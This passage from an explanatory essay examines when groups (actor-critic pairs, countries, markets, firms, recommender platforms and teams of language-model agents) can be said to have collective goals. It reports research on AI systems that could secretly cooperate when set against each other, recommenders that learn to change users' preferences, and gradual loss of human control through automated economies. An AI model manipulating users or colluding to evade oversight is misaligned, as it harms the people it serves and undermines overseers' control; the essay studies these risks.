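3. Specify a mapping between the two models. One part of it translates outcomes, for example by turning a thousand votes into one national decision. The other part translates interventions, which are changes that someone makes to policies or circumstances.
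4. Check that interventions give matching results. Making a change in the detailed model and translating the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the change and making it in the simple model.

In symbols, the requirement is:

P(τ(*V*); *y*) = P\*(*V*\*; ω(*y*))

Here *y* is an intervention on the detailed model and *V* stands for the outcomes. τ translates outcomes, ω translates interventions, and the asterisks mark the simple model. A combination of policies is an equilibrium if no member wants to change its own policy while the others keep theirs. When there are several equilibria, the two models must agree on the whole set of possible results. If the simple model passes, it is a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

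### An actor and a critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to a common design in reinforcement learning, a method of training programs with rewards. The design has two parts, neither of which is scored on the reward itself. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored on its accuracy. The actor chooses an action, and its score is the critic's prediction for that action.

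Suppose the actor can press button A, which switches on a lamp 30 percent of the time, or button B, which does so 80 percent of the time. A reward follows 90 percent of the time when the lamp is on and 20 percent of the time when it is off. The critic's most accurate predictions are then:

- Button A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- Button B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The actor presses B because B has the higher prediction. A single agent that wanted the reward would press B too. If someone reverses the rule, the reward becomes 90 percent likely when the lamp is off and 20 percent likely when it is on. The predictions then become 0.69 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A, as the single agent would.

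Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models match for every setting of these probabilities. The actor and critic together therefore count as one agent that maximises reward, although neither part does. This explains why the system seems to have an incentive to influence the lamp, even though a standard method for working out an agent's incentives implies that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested the single-agent model as an alternative in 2023, but had not shown why it was legitimate.

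The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always gave A a prediction of 0.99, the actor would press A even when B was much more likely to bring the reward. The simple model has no critic, so the mapping doesn't cover this intervention and the test doesn't include it. The pair counts as one agent for changes in the lamp and the reward, but not for changes in the link between its parts.

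### Two agents with the same goal

Two agents can share a goal without counting as one agent. In an example adapted from Jørgensen and colleagues, two friends want to meet but can't contact each other. Meeting at the new café is worth 2 to each, meeting at the old café is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing.

Suppose each friend makes the best response to what the other is doing. If both are going to the new café, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both are going to the old one, because a friend who switched alone would miss the other. A single agent controlling both friends would always send them to the new café. The friends therefore fail the test, because the detailed model has two equilibria and the simple model has one.

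They pass if each friend instead chooses assuming that the other will respond to that choice. Both then go to the new café, as a single agent would have them do. The friends have the same goal in both cases, so whether they form a collective agent depends on how they reason. This could matter for AI agents, because some may interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's internal parameters.

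### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from the country's own pollution, up to a point, and loses from the world total:

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

Here *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The researchers intervened by lowering *a*, as a tax or a publicity campaign might. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, with *A*, *B* and *D* in place of the citizens' values. A country like that chooses:

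*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated interventions how changes in citizens' preferences affect each country's *A*/*B*, and the researchers tested it on 500 more. For comparison, a baseline always predicted the level of pollution from before the intervention. They tried three voting systems:

- Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting: citizens report their preferences, payments make it worth their while to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
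- Median voting: the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for.
- Random dictator: a citizen drawn at random decides.

| Voting system | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The VCG result was almost certain in advance because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has exactly the same form as each citizen's own function. Each country is therefore a single agent in this model, and the remaining error comes from the learning. Median voting does not guarantee this. The prediction probably works there because a country that adopts its median citizen's choice acts much as that citizen would, although an intervention can change who the median citizen is.

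Under a random dictator, each country follows one perfectly coherent person in any given vote, but nobody can predict who it will be. Even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large as under the other systems. The failure therefore shows only that no single goal predicts what such a country does from one vote to the next, and the country may still have a goal in any particular vote.

The two successes are weaker evidence for collective agency than they appear. Once *D*/*B* is fixed, we can fit any level of pollution by choosing *A*/*B*. If *D*/*B* is 0.2 and the world total is 8, for instance, a country that emits 3 units has an *A*/*B* of 9.2, and one that emits 1 unit has an *A*/*B* of 5.2. A network that learned to predict pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done equally well. The scores show that we can predict a country's pollution from citizens'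 preferences, but we would need a comparison with such a network to know whether treating the country as an agent helps.

### When a higher-level agent cannot emerge

The framework can also rule out a collective agent. To exclude the trivial goal of being indifferent to everything, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes with its circumstances. They prove that a group can't form a non-trivial agent under three assumptions:

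- Each part that contributes to the group's decision has a fixed policy, whatever happens to the rest of the system.
- The simple model preserves every distinction in the information that feeds into the decision.
- Every possible setting of the simple model corresponds to some setting of the detailed one.

A part with a fixed policy can still respond to events. A vending machine delivers different snacks for different buttons, but it would keep delivering them if they were poisonous, and so would several such machines together.

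Without the assumption about information, an agent's policy can appear to change when only its inputs have changed. Suppose a clerk always approves online applications and always rejects paper ones. If the simple model records only that an application arrived, a rise in online applications will make the clerk look more lenient, although the clerk's policy hasn't changed.

This result is relevant to the original Daisyworld, where each kind of daisy has a fixed growth rule. If we treat growth as the decision and keep the local temperatures separate, the daisies apparently can't form a non-trivial agent, however steady they keep the planet's temperature.

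The result is harder to apply to AI systems. Once training ends, a language model's parameters usually stay fixed, so in this framework it may have a fixed policy. But it can read about a change in its circumstances and act differently. If we count what it reads as information, the proof may rule out a collective agent even though the group adapts to every change that someone describes to it. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could help show that AI systems assigned to argue against each other are not secretly cooperating. Any such assurance would depend on how the modeller distinguishes information from circumstances.

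### What the test leaves open

The choice of mapping matters just as much. Jørgensen and colleagues place few general limits on how a mapping may translate interventions, and say that further limits must come from the context. If a mapping is flexible, most of the predictive success can come from the mapping rather than the goals, as may have happened with the neural network used for the countries. The test can also be too easy if it covers only a narrow set of interventions. The simulation changed only how much citizens valued pollution, so it doesn't show whether the same country-level goals would still predict anything after a change in the harm pollution does.

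In both the actor-critic example and the simulation, the researchers also wrote the members' goals into the detailed model. For a real group, someone would first have to establish that the members are agents and what they want, and many different goals can fit the same behaviour. The models describe policies that have settled into an equilibrium, but AI agents that learn from one another may cycle and never settle.

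Even a perfect match doesn't explain why the group exists. Engineers put an actor and a critic together because the combination is good at getting rewards, but two programs that came to interact in the same way by accident would pass the test equally well. We can predict how the pair will respond to a new reward without knowing its origin, but to predict whether the pair will stay together, we need to know what brought the programs together and what would separate them.

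## Markets, firms and platforms

Social scientists often explain why a practice exists by what it is good for. The philosopher Harold Kincaid observes in *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* that the purposes they cite generally belong to society or a social group, not to any individual. His two examples are Marx, who thought that the state served the interests of the ruling class, and Émile Durkheim, who, as Kincaid reads him, held that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity. However, Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) say in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* that Durkheim described how the division of labour holds industrial societies together and deliberately avoided claiming that it arose for that reason.

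### Benefits without a mechanism

In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the political theorist Jon Elster objected that Marxists explained practices by their benefits without showing how those benefits kept the practices going. A year later he set out five conditions, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reproduce. An effect F on a group Z explains a practice X only if:

1. X produces F.
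2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who carry on X do not intend F.
4. The members of Z do not recognise F, or at least do not realise that X causes it.
5. F keeps X going through a feedback loop that runs through Z.

The sociologist Robert Merton discussed Hopi ceremonies meant to bring rain. The ceremonies can't do that, but they strengthen ties between relatives. By Elster's standard, the stronger ties explain a ceremony only if they keep people performing it. Perhaps families that feel closer are more willing to gather again the next year. Elster complained that social scientists usually assumed such a feedback loop without showing that it existed.

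He also objected to theorists who adjust the timescale. Suppose a theorist claims that the state serves capitalists, and the state then shortens the working day against their wishes. The theorist can always reply that healthier workers will benefit capitalists in the long run. People can accept a loss now for a later gain because they plan. But if the state survives only through its effects on capitalists, the immediate harm should weaken it before any benefit arrives.

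Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa accept the demand for a mechanism but reject the third and fourth conditions, since people are usually aware of an effect that keeps recurring. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, describes an intermediate case, in which nobody plans a practice's effect but people later notice it and keep the practice because of it. This is a valid feedback loop and probably a common one.

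The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had defended Marx's theory of history in a 1978 book, replied that we can know that a benefit explains a practice before we know how. He relied on what he called consequence laws, which have roughly this form:

(X → F) → X

If X would produce F, then X comes to exist. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of university seminar notes, quotes a comparison with the giraffe. Someone could have good reason to think giraffes have long necks because long necks are useful, without knowing about natural selection.

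Suppose large factories appear in an industry when, and only when, large-scale production would be cheaper. Cohen treats this pattern as evidence that the savings explain the factories, whether owners foresaw the savings or small rivals went bankrupt. But we would see the same pattern if the machinery that makes production cheap were also too big for a small building. The factories would then be large because of the machines, not the savings. To rule this out, we could look for industries with bulky machines that save no money, but that would already be much of the work of finding the mechanism.

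*Spiegazione funzionale e meccanismi sociali* grants that a real consequence law would make a mechanism unnecessary, but faults Cohen for neglecting how to gather evidence for such a law. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's mechanisms are a better basis for functional explanation than Cohen's laws, even though Elster criticized functional explanation. Doolittle challenged Lovelock much as Elster challenged the Marxists. He accepted that a planetary feedback might benefit life, but asked what could have produced it because of that benefit.

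### What a market restores

Economists rarely talk about functions, but Jackson thinks many of them rely on the idea when they use efficiency to explain why markets are superior. Economists usually call an outcome efficient if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Jackson lists three kinds of cause that might support a functional explanation: purposeful behaviour, natural selection and self-correction. Self-correction looks the most promising for a market.

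In a hypothetical town where a loaf costs *p* pounds, customers want 120 − 10*p* loaves a day and bakers are willing to bake 20*p*. At £4, both numbers are 80. At £5, bakers bake 100 loaves and sell 70, so they have a reason to cut the price. At £3, customers want 90 loaves but bakers make only 60, so bakers can charge more. The market can reach £4 from above or below, and it recovers from mistakes. The price is also something like the separate signal that distinguishes a thermostat from a marble in a bowl. If a government fixes it at £3, the shortage of 30 loaves will persist.

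The market restores a match between the amounts people want to buy and sell, not a particular price. If a poor harvest halves the number of loaves bakers will make at each price, the price settles at £6, with 60 loaves sold.

That match need not be efficient. Suppose, with the harvest back to normal, that smoke from the ovens does £3 of damage to neighbours for every loaf. The efficient output is then 60 loaves, because the last loaf is worth £6 to its buyer and costs £3 to bake and £3 in damage. If the bakers agreed to make only 60, the price would rise to £6. Each baker could then profit by baking more, and competition would push output back to an inefficient 80. So "the market seeks efficiency" is at best true of markets without such side effects.

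### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested whether a market's efficiency depends on its traders' intelligence by replacing human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers make offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Each buyer had a value for each unit, and each seller had a cost. The programs chose their bids and offers at random from a fixed range, without remembering anything or trying to make a profit.

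In one version, a program could bid or ask any price in the range. In the other, a budget rule stopped buyers from paying more than a unit was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them. Gode and Sunder also ran the markets with business students. They measured efficiency as the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain possible. Average efficiency over five markets was about 78 percent for programs without the budget rule, about 99 percent for programs with it and about 98 percent for the students. In one market, the programs without the rule achieved less than half of the possible gain.

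A smaller example helps explain why the budget rule works so well. Three buyers value a unit at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £3, £5 and £9. The total gain is largest, at £10, when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. The rule alone doesn't guarantee this. All six could trade without anyone losing money if the £10 buyer bought from the £9 seller, the £8 buyer from the £5 seller and the £4 buyer from the £3 seller, but the total gain would be only £5. However, a buyer who can bid up to £10 will outbid one limited to £4 about 80 percent of the time, even if both bid at random, so units usually go to the people who value them most.

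Later work found that this result also depends on a detail of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated it and traced it partly to an unnoticed assumption in the trading rules, that every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers and the traders then drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed this feature, and the budget rule was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then improved efficiency sharply, whereas under the original rules it had made results slightly worse, so how much traders' intelligence matters depends on the market's rules.

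The stronger reason to doubt that this auction has a goal, when its outcome comes from rules alone, is that it doesn't correct its mistakes. If the £4 buyer gets a unit that the £10 buyer wanted, the £4 buyer keeps it, because buyers can't resell. The rules make bad trades unlikely, so the auction has some plasticity but very little recovery. The traders' lack of intelligence is a weaker reason for doubt, because no single cell in an animal knows the animal's goals either.

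A price ceiling provides a test of the intentional stance. A ceiling above the equilibrium price should make no difference to a market that is simply heading for equilibrium, but in laboratory experiments it does. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that a model with random traders accounted for many, but not all, of these departures from the equilibrium prediction. A ceiling matters in that model because it removes the highest offers. Where the two predictions differ, the model of random traders is more accurate than the assumption that the market has equilibrium as its goal.

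### Which firms survive

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian asked what economists could predict about firms if managers had no idea how to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road it was could predict where people would still be driving later, although nobody had chosen it for the petrol. Likewise, firms that lose money eventually close, and those that remain look as if they had chosen well.

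Alchian argued that firms need only make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that competition leaves firms that behave as if they were maximising profit. Whether it does depends on how strong the competition is. A less efficient firm can survive unless more efficient rivals eliminate its profit.

The argument holds only if firms differ, keep their differences for long enough, and survive at different rates because of them. Suppose half the firms in a group use a pricing rule that gives them a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, and the other half use one that gives them an 85 percent chance. If every firm keeps its rule, about 75 percent of the survivors will be using the better one after ten years. If every firm instead picks a rule at random each January, about half will be using the better one at the start of each year,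 however many firms have failed.

Chad Syverson (2011) reported that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. This variation supports the argument's first premise, but it is also a problem for Friedman, because strong selection should have removed more of the weak plants.

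There is also good evidence of differential survival in some industries. Lucia Foster and colleagues found in 2006 that nearly all the growth of labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from more productive shops replacing less productive ones. In a 2008 study of manufacturers, Foster, Syverson and John Haltiwanger separated productivity from the prices that plants could charge. They found that profitability determined which plants survived, and that demand for a plant's products mattered more than its efficiency. Selection therefore favours profitable firms, and a firm can be profitable because it is efficient or because its customers have few alternatives.

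Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested retention in an experiment on Indian textile firms. They gave some plants free advice on quality control, stock and maintenance, and productivity at those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. The firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information, and competition had not driven out the badly managed firms. Nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still better managed than the comparison plants. This suggests that firms retain useful practices, but less reliably than organisms retain genes.

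Firms can also survive by impressing people. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe research on organisations that adopt procedures because they look legitimate, which helps the organisations attract staff, partners and grants. Such a procedure may have been selected for its effect on an organisation's reputation without improving its output. Even when an efficient firm outlasts its rivals, this may be mere sorting if customers are choosing between individual products and the firm as a whole adds nothing.

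### A department store's prices

A firm's stated goals, its decision procedures and the behaviour that competition selects can all differ. In the early 1960s, Richard Cyert and James March studied how a department store set its prices. For ordinary goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $12 came to $20, so it would sell for $19.95. This rule gave the exact price for 188 of the 197 items in their sample.

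A store like this might state that its goal was to serve its customers, and its owners might want as much profit as possible. Cyert and March could not have predicted the $19.95 price from either statement. If the cost rose to $13, the rule would give $21.95, whereas a manager maximising profit would first consider how many customers the higher price would drive away. The rule is therefore more useful for predicting next week's prices. But if the store lost money for several years, its owners would probably change the rule, and their wish for profit would then be more informative.

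Competition might explain why the store had that rule and not another. Perhaps stores with much lower margins could not pay their rent. If so, covering the store's costs is a function of the margin under the selection test, even if the buyers thought of the margin only as customary.

Stated goals can also change to fit what has survived. In another example from Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, the Young Men's Christian Association at first focused narrowly on religious conversion. As it slowly opened its membership to people of all ages and religions, its goal became character development through exercise and social activities. Predictions of its behaviour based on its founding purpose would have become less accurate over time.

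It is more legitimate to attribute goals of its own to a firm than to a market. Many firms have a board that sets a target, compares results with it and adjusts the firm's plans. These firms also have procedures that keep the board's decisions consistent when its members change. A market has no comparable body that sets a target for the whole.

### Does a recommender platform aim at polarisation?

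A social media platform combines designed and undesigned parts. Engineers build the system that ranks posts, but nobody plans what millions of people will write in response to it. A typical ranking system works as follows:

1. For each post a user might see, a model estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
2. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the engineers have chosen, and adds the results.
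3. It shows the posts with the highest totals first.
4. It records what the user does, and the engineers use the records to train the model further.

The designers aim for engagement, and the weights determine what counts as engagement. In 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a recipe and a 1 percent chance of reacting angrily to it. On those two signals alone, the recipe scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01, or 0.15. A political post with a 4 percent chance of each scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.04, or 0.24, so the user sees the political post first.

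Some critics conclude that such a platform, taken as a whole, aims to polarise its users. The claim needs an outcome that researchers can measure, and the usual one is affective polarisation, or how much people dislike supporters of the other party. It also needs evidence that platforms cause it, which is mixed:

- Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose with the latest tweets from the accounts people followed. The ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose.
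- Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content 1,256 users of X saw during the 2024 American election campaign. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with less hostile content and colder with more.
- Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change.
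- Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users of X between the ranked and chronological feeds for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the ranked feed on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on affective polarisation.

Ranking can raise hostility under some conditions, but turning it off does not reliably reduce hostility. Even a large effect would show only that platforms cause polarisation, not that polarisation is their goal.

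The self-correction test is whether polarisation returns to a particular level after something pushes it down. Nobody has found a process that brings it back to such a level. The likeliest feedback is amplifying, with hostile posts attracting replies that encourage people to write more hostile posts. This should also work in reverse, with less hostility leading to fewer hostile replies. In the experiment on X, turning off the ranked feed did not undo its political effects, because people kept following the activists they had found through it. This makes the change last, but it is not a correction towards a target.

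Engagement does pass the test. Companies try out changes on a small share of users and usually abandon those that reduce activity, and retraining adapts the model when people's tastes change. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to documents that *The Washington Post* reported on in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were just as active. A system that aimed at anger should have found another way to provoke it, but this one maintained engagement with somewhat less anger.

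Under the selection test, the function of a ranking depends on why the company kept that version. If versions that showed hostile posts won trials because those posts raised engagement, then raising engagement is the function of showing them, and any lasting change in users' feelings is a by-product. Polarisation could acquire a function if polarised users came back more often and this helped some versions win. But trials generally last only weeks, so slow changes in people's politics would have little time to affect the result.

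The danger is greater with systems that plan further ahead. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations in 2022 that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period can learn to make users easier to engage by changing what they want. If changing users' politics made them easier to engage, we would have a reason to attribute that change to the recommender as a means to engagement. We could test for this by making calm users more profitable than angry ones and checking whether the system began to calm people down.

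The intentional stance also favours engagement over polarisation as the goal to attribute to the platform. For a user who loves cookery and ignores politics, "it wants engagement" predicts recipes, while "it wants polarisation" predicts arguments about immigration. The engagement goal doesn't explain everything about the platform, because users find uses for it that its designers did not foresee. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that users' innovations have often changed the character and purpose of social media products. But attributing a polarisation goal doesn't improve the predictions, since they differ from those of the engagement goal only in cases where they are wrong.

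None of this excuses a company that knows its product makes people more hostile. If executives learn about the effect and keep the ranking because of it, they make polarisation one of the platform's purposes. If they keep the ranking for its profits despite the effect, polarisation remains a side effect, but people can still hold them responsible for it.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

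Many people would reject the distinction between a system's purpose and its well-known side effects. They often quote the British management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) presented the maxim as a plain fact and a better starting point than good intentions or moral judgements. He had already used it in a 1979 book, with some deliberately absurd examples. In one, he concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by train, since his home in Wales was 40 miles from a main-line station. He accepted that an observer imputes a purpose to a system, so another passenger might impute a different one.

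Engineers use the maxim as a reminder to study how a system behaves instead of trusting its description, while critics of institutions use it to infer what the people in charge secretly want. *Systems* (2024), an essay by the technologist Anil Dash, recommends starting by assuming that a system's outputs are exactly what it was designed to produce. This assumption can be useful for examining a tax form, but it cannot be literally true of a system that nobody designed.

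The writer Scott Alexander criticized the maxim in 2025. He argued that it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander 2025), he answered his critics with an argument close to Dennett's. A hospital offered a cheap and easy way to cure more patients will probably accept it, but it will refuse a proposal to get a good doctor drinking again so that the cure rate stays at two-thirds. We can predict both responses by assuming that the hospital tries to cure as many patients as possible, but neither by assuming that its purpose is to cure two-thirds of them.

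Alexander also warned against treating opposing groups as one system. In San Francisco, as he describes it, some organisations build shelters for homeless people, while others oppose forcing people to use them. Their efforts partly cancel out, which may prolong homelessness. Someone who knows what each group wants will understand this situation better than someone who treats the groups as a single system that aims to preserve homelessness.

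In a reply, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Aashish Reddy reserves the word "goals" for individuals, who have them in mind, and "purposes" for systems. The hospital's results are poor evidence of its purpose because cancer is hard to cure, and no reorganisation would change that. But if a civil service rewards caution, and different rewards would produce faster change, Reddy thinks its slowness is better evidence of its purpose than its leaders' speeches are.

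The contrast between hard problems and bad incentives is useful, but it does not separate purposes from side effects. New York could replace its diesel buses with electric ones, so the emissions depend on how the city has organised its transport, but they are still not what the buses are for. Reddy also says that we can tell a bird's wings are for flight from what they do, though nobody designed them. But by that reasoning, a heart's purpose would include its thumping sound. We need selection, or at least some evidence that the system would restore the effect, to tell which of the many things a system does is its purpose.

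Alexander concedes too much when he says that the maxim makes sense if we have to talk about the purpose of an undesigned system with no people in it. Such a system has no stated intentions to consult, so we need a test that separates purposes from by-products even more, and the maxim does not provide one. It would imply that the purpose of oxygen-producing microbes on the early Earth was both to poison their neighbours and to prepare the air for animals.

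### Economies and states

The largest systems of this kind are whole economies and states, and some AI researchers worry that these could come to pursue goals that no human has. Andrew Critch (2021) described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to much the same outcome whichever agents carry them out. In one of his stories, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with one another. Any company that slows down to consult people loses business to those that don't. Production grows until it uses up resources that humans need to survive, such as clean water and breathable air, although nobody intended this.

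Critch's processes have a kind of plasticity, because replacing one company or one AI system makes little difference. Gode and Sunder's auction is similar, since students and random programs reach nearly the same efficiency. But the auction's outcome can still be very sensitive to the rules. Removing the budget rule cut the programs' efficiency by about 20 percentage points. A process that survives the replacement of its members therefore might not survive a change in the law.

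*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises as the claim that incentives could lead the economy, culture and states each to drift away from human preferences. Firms now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to consider what people want. Those reasons would weaken if AI systems did most of the work. Suppose a general strike would now cost a government half its revenue. If companies running AI systems paid most of the taxes, the same strike might cost it 2 percent, and the government would have much less reason to negotiate.

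Some evidence for the general mechanism comes from countries that depend on oil, where governments can raise money without taxing many people. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make states less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following individual countries over much longer periods. The effect of taxpayers losing leverage may therefore depend heavily on a country's existing institutions.

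This argument depends on what firms and officials gain from serving people, and on which of them survive if they stop, so it does not need the economy or the state to have a goal. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. An economy could stop providing what people want without having any other goal, just as a machine can wear out and stop doing its job.

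Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa go further and consider it a mistake to attribute goals to "capitalism" or "society", partly because neither is a bounded organism that dies when someone tampers with its parts. That conclusion seems hasty, since they also accept that a group can be goal-directed without any conscious goal if it shows plasticity and recovery. An economy might meet those conditions for some outcomes. For example, a government might tax automation, and companies might respond by moving abroad, finding loopholes and lobbying. If they kept at it until output was growing at its former rate, "the economy seeks growth" would be a fair summary.

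A goal of growth attributed to an economy would still be a summary of what many companies did for their own reasons. A government that knew the companies' costs and options could predict which loophole they would probably use first, and whether a tax agreed with neighbouring countries would stop them from leaving. The goal would become useful in its own right only if it predicted that growth would recover even after the government had changed the companies' incentives too. Nobody has shown this for an economy, and the people who resist such a tax are likely to be particular owners, managers and officials, whose interests a government can find out.

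## Populations and teams of AI systems

A collective goal is easier to look for in a group of AI agents than in an economy, because researchers can copy the agents, rerun them with one thing changed, and often read their reasoning. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that narrow AI tools might together act as a goal-directed whole, even if it would not help to describe any one of them as having goals.

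Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett in attributing a goal only when it helps with prediction. Their standard example is a termite colony. The goal of building a mound predicts much of what the colony does, though it would be odd to attribute that goal to a single termite. For AI, they imagine moderation bots on a large social network. Programmers have told each bot only to raise engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, yet together the bots steadily shift users' political views.

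The termites meet Dennett's criterion better than the bots do. If someone breaks a hole in the mound, the colony repairs it, as we would predict from the goal attributed to it. The bots are more like the platforms that critics accuse of aiming at polarisation. Nothing in the example suggests that the bots would give up any engagement to keep users' views shifted, so the shift looks like a harmful by-product.

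Hammond and colleagues called the subject speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among language-model agents. Since then, several experiments and one serious incident have provided evidence.

### Shared, assigned and emergent goals

A group of AI systems can appear to have a goal because its members already share one, because an organiser has assigned one, or because one has arisen from their interaction. Hammond and colleagues worry mainly about the last case, but all three can look alike from outside.

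*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples of how similarly copies of a model behave. When 30 agents based on the same model started building a game together, 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their separate versions of the code. They did not need to agree on the name, because the same model tends to do the same thing in the same situation. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, and it would be absurd to attribute the goal of gridlock to the group.

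Anthropic also assigned a team of 45 agents the goal of finding security flaws in 15 open-source programs and gave them a forum for coordinating. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic had planned the team's goal but not how the agents would divide the work, much as Ashby planned his homeostat's search for stability but not its wiring.

### Fifty agents and a majority

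To find out whether interaction can lead a group to a position that its members do not favour, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most of the pairs were political, but a few were trivial, such as cats against dogs. Each simulation used 50 copies of one model, which began with a chosen mixture of the two opinions:

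1. The program picked an agent at random.
2. It showed that agent the opinions of the other 49, in random order and under random names.
3. The agent replied with the opinion it wanted to support, which became its new opinion.
4. The program picked another agent and repeated the process.

The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt neither told them to agree nor rewarded them for agreeing.

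If *N*_A agents support opinion A and *N*_B support opinion B, the state of the group is *m* = (*N*_A − *N*_B)/*N*. It is 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B, and 0 when the group is evenly split. For almost every model and pair of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A closely followed one rule:

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh β(*m* + *h*)]

The tanh function rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning, which is positive if they favour A. If β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, for example, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69 percent of the time. If four-fifths of the others support B, it chooses A only 17 percent of the time.

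We can work out when a group that leans towards A can nevertheless remain agreed on B:

1. In a steady state, the share of agents who would choose A equals the share who already support it. This gives *m* = tanh β(*m* + *h*).
2. If β is more than 1 and the leaning is weak, the equation has two stable solutions, a majority for A and a majority for B, with a tipping point between them. As the leaning towards A grows, the tipping point moves closer to the majority for B, until the two meet and disappear.
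3. Where they meet, both sides of the equation have the same slope, so β(1 − *m*²) = 1. If β is 2, *m* is −0.707.
4. Putting that value back into the first equation gives *h* = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

So when β is 2, a majority for B can last only if *h* is below about 0.27:

| Leaning towards A (*h*) | Chance of choosing A at an even split | Support for A within a lasting majority for B | Support for A needed to tip the group |
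|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 3% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 6% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 77% | No such majority lasts | Any |

These figures are exact only for very large groups. In a group of 50, a run of unlikely choices would eventually overturn the majority for B, though this could take a very long time.

For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a majority can last against the agents' leaning. The figure was about 60 percent for a version of Gemini and 30 percent for a small version of GPT-5. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting groups with 95 percent support for the opinion the agents leaned against. They tested 20 pairs for each model, 10 times each. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups kept that opinion from those where they switched to the one they leaned toward.

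The researchers also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Gemma agents lean towards classifying people by gender identity rather than biological sex. Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 reversed the group's position, and it stayed reversed after they were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

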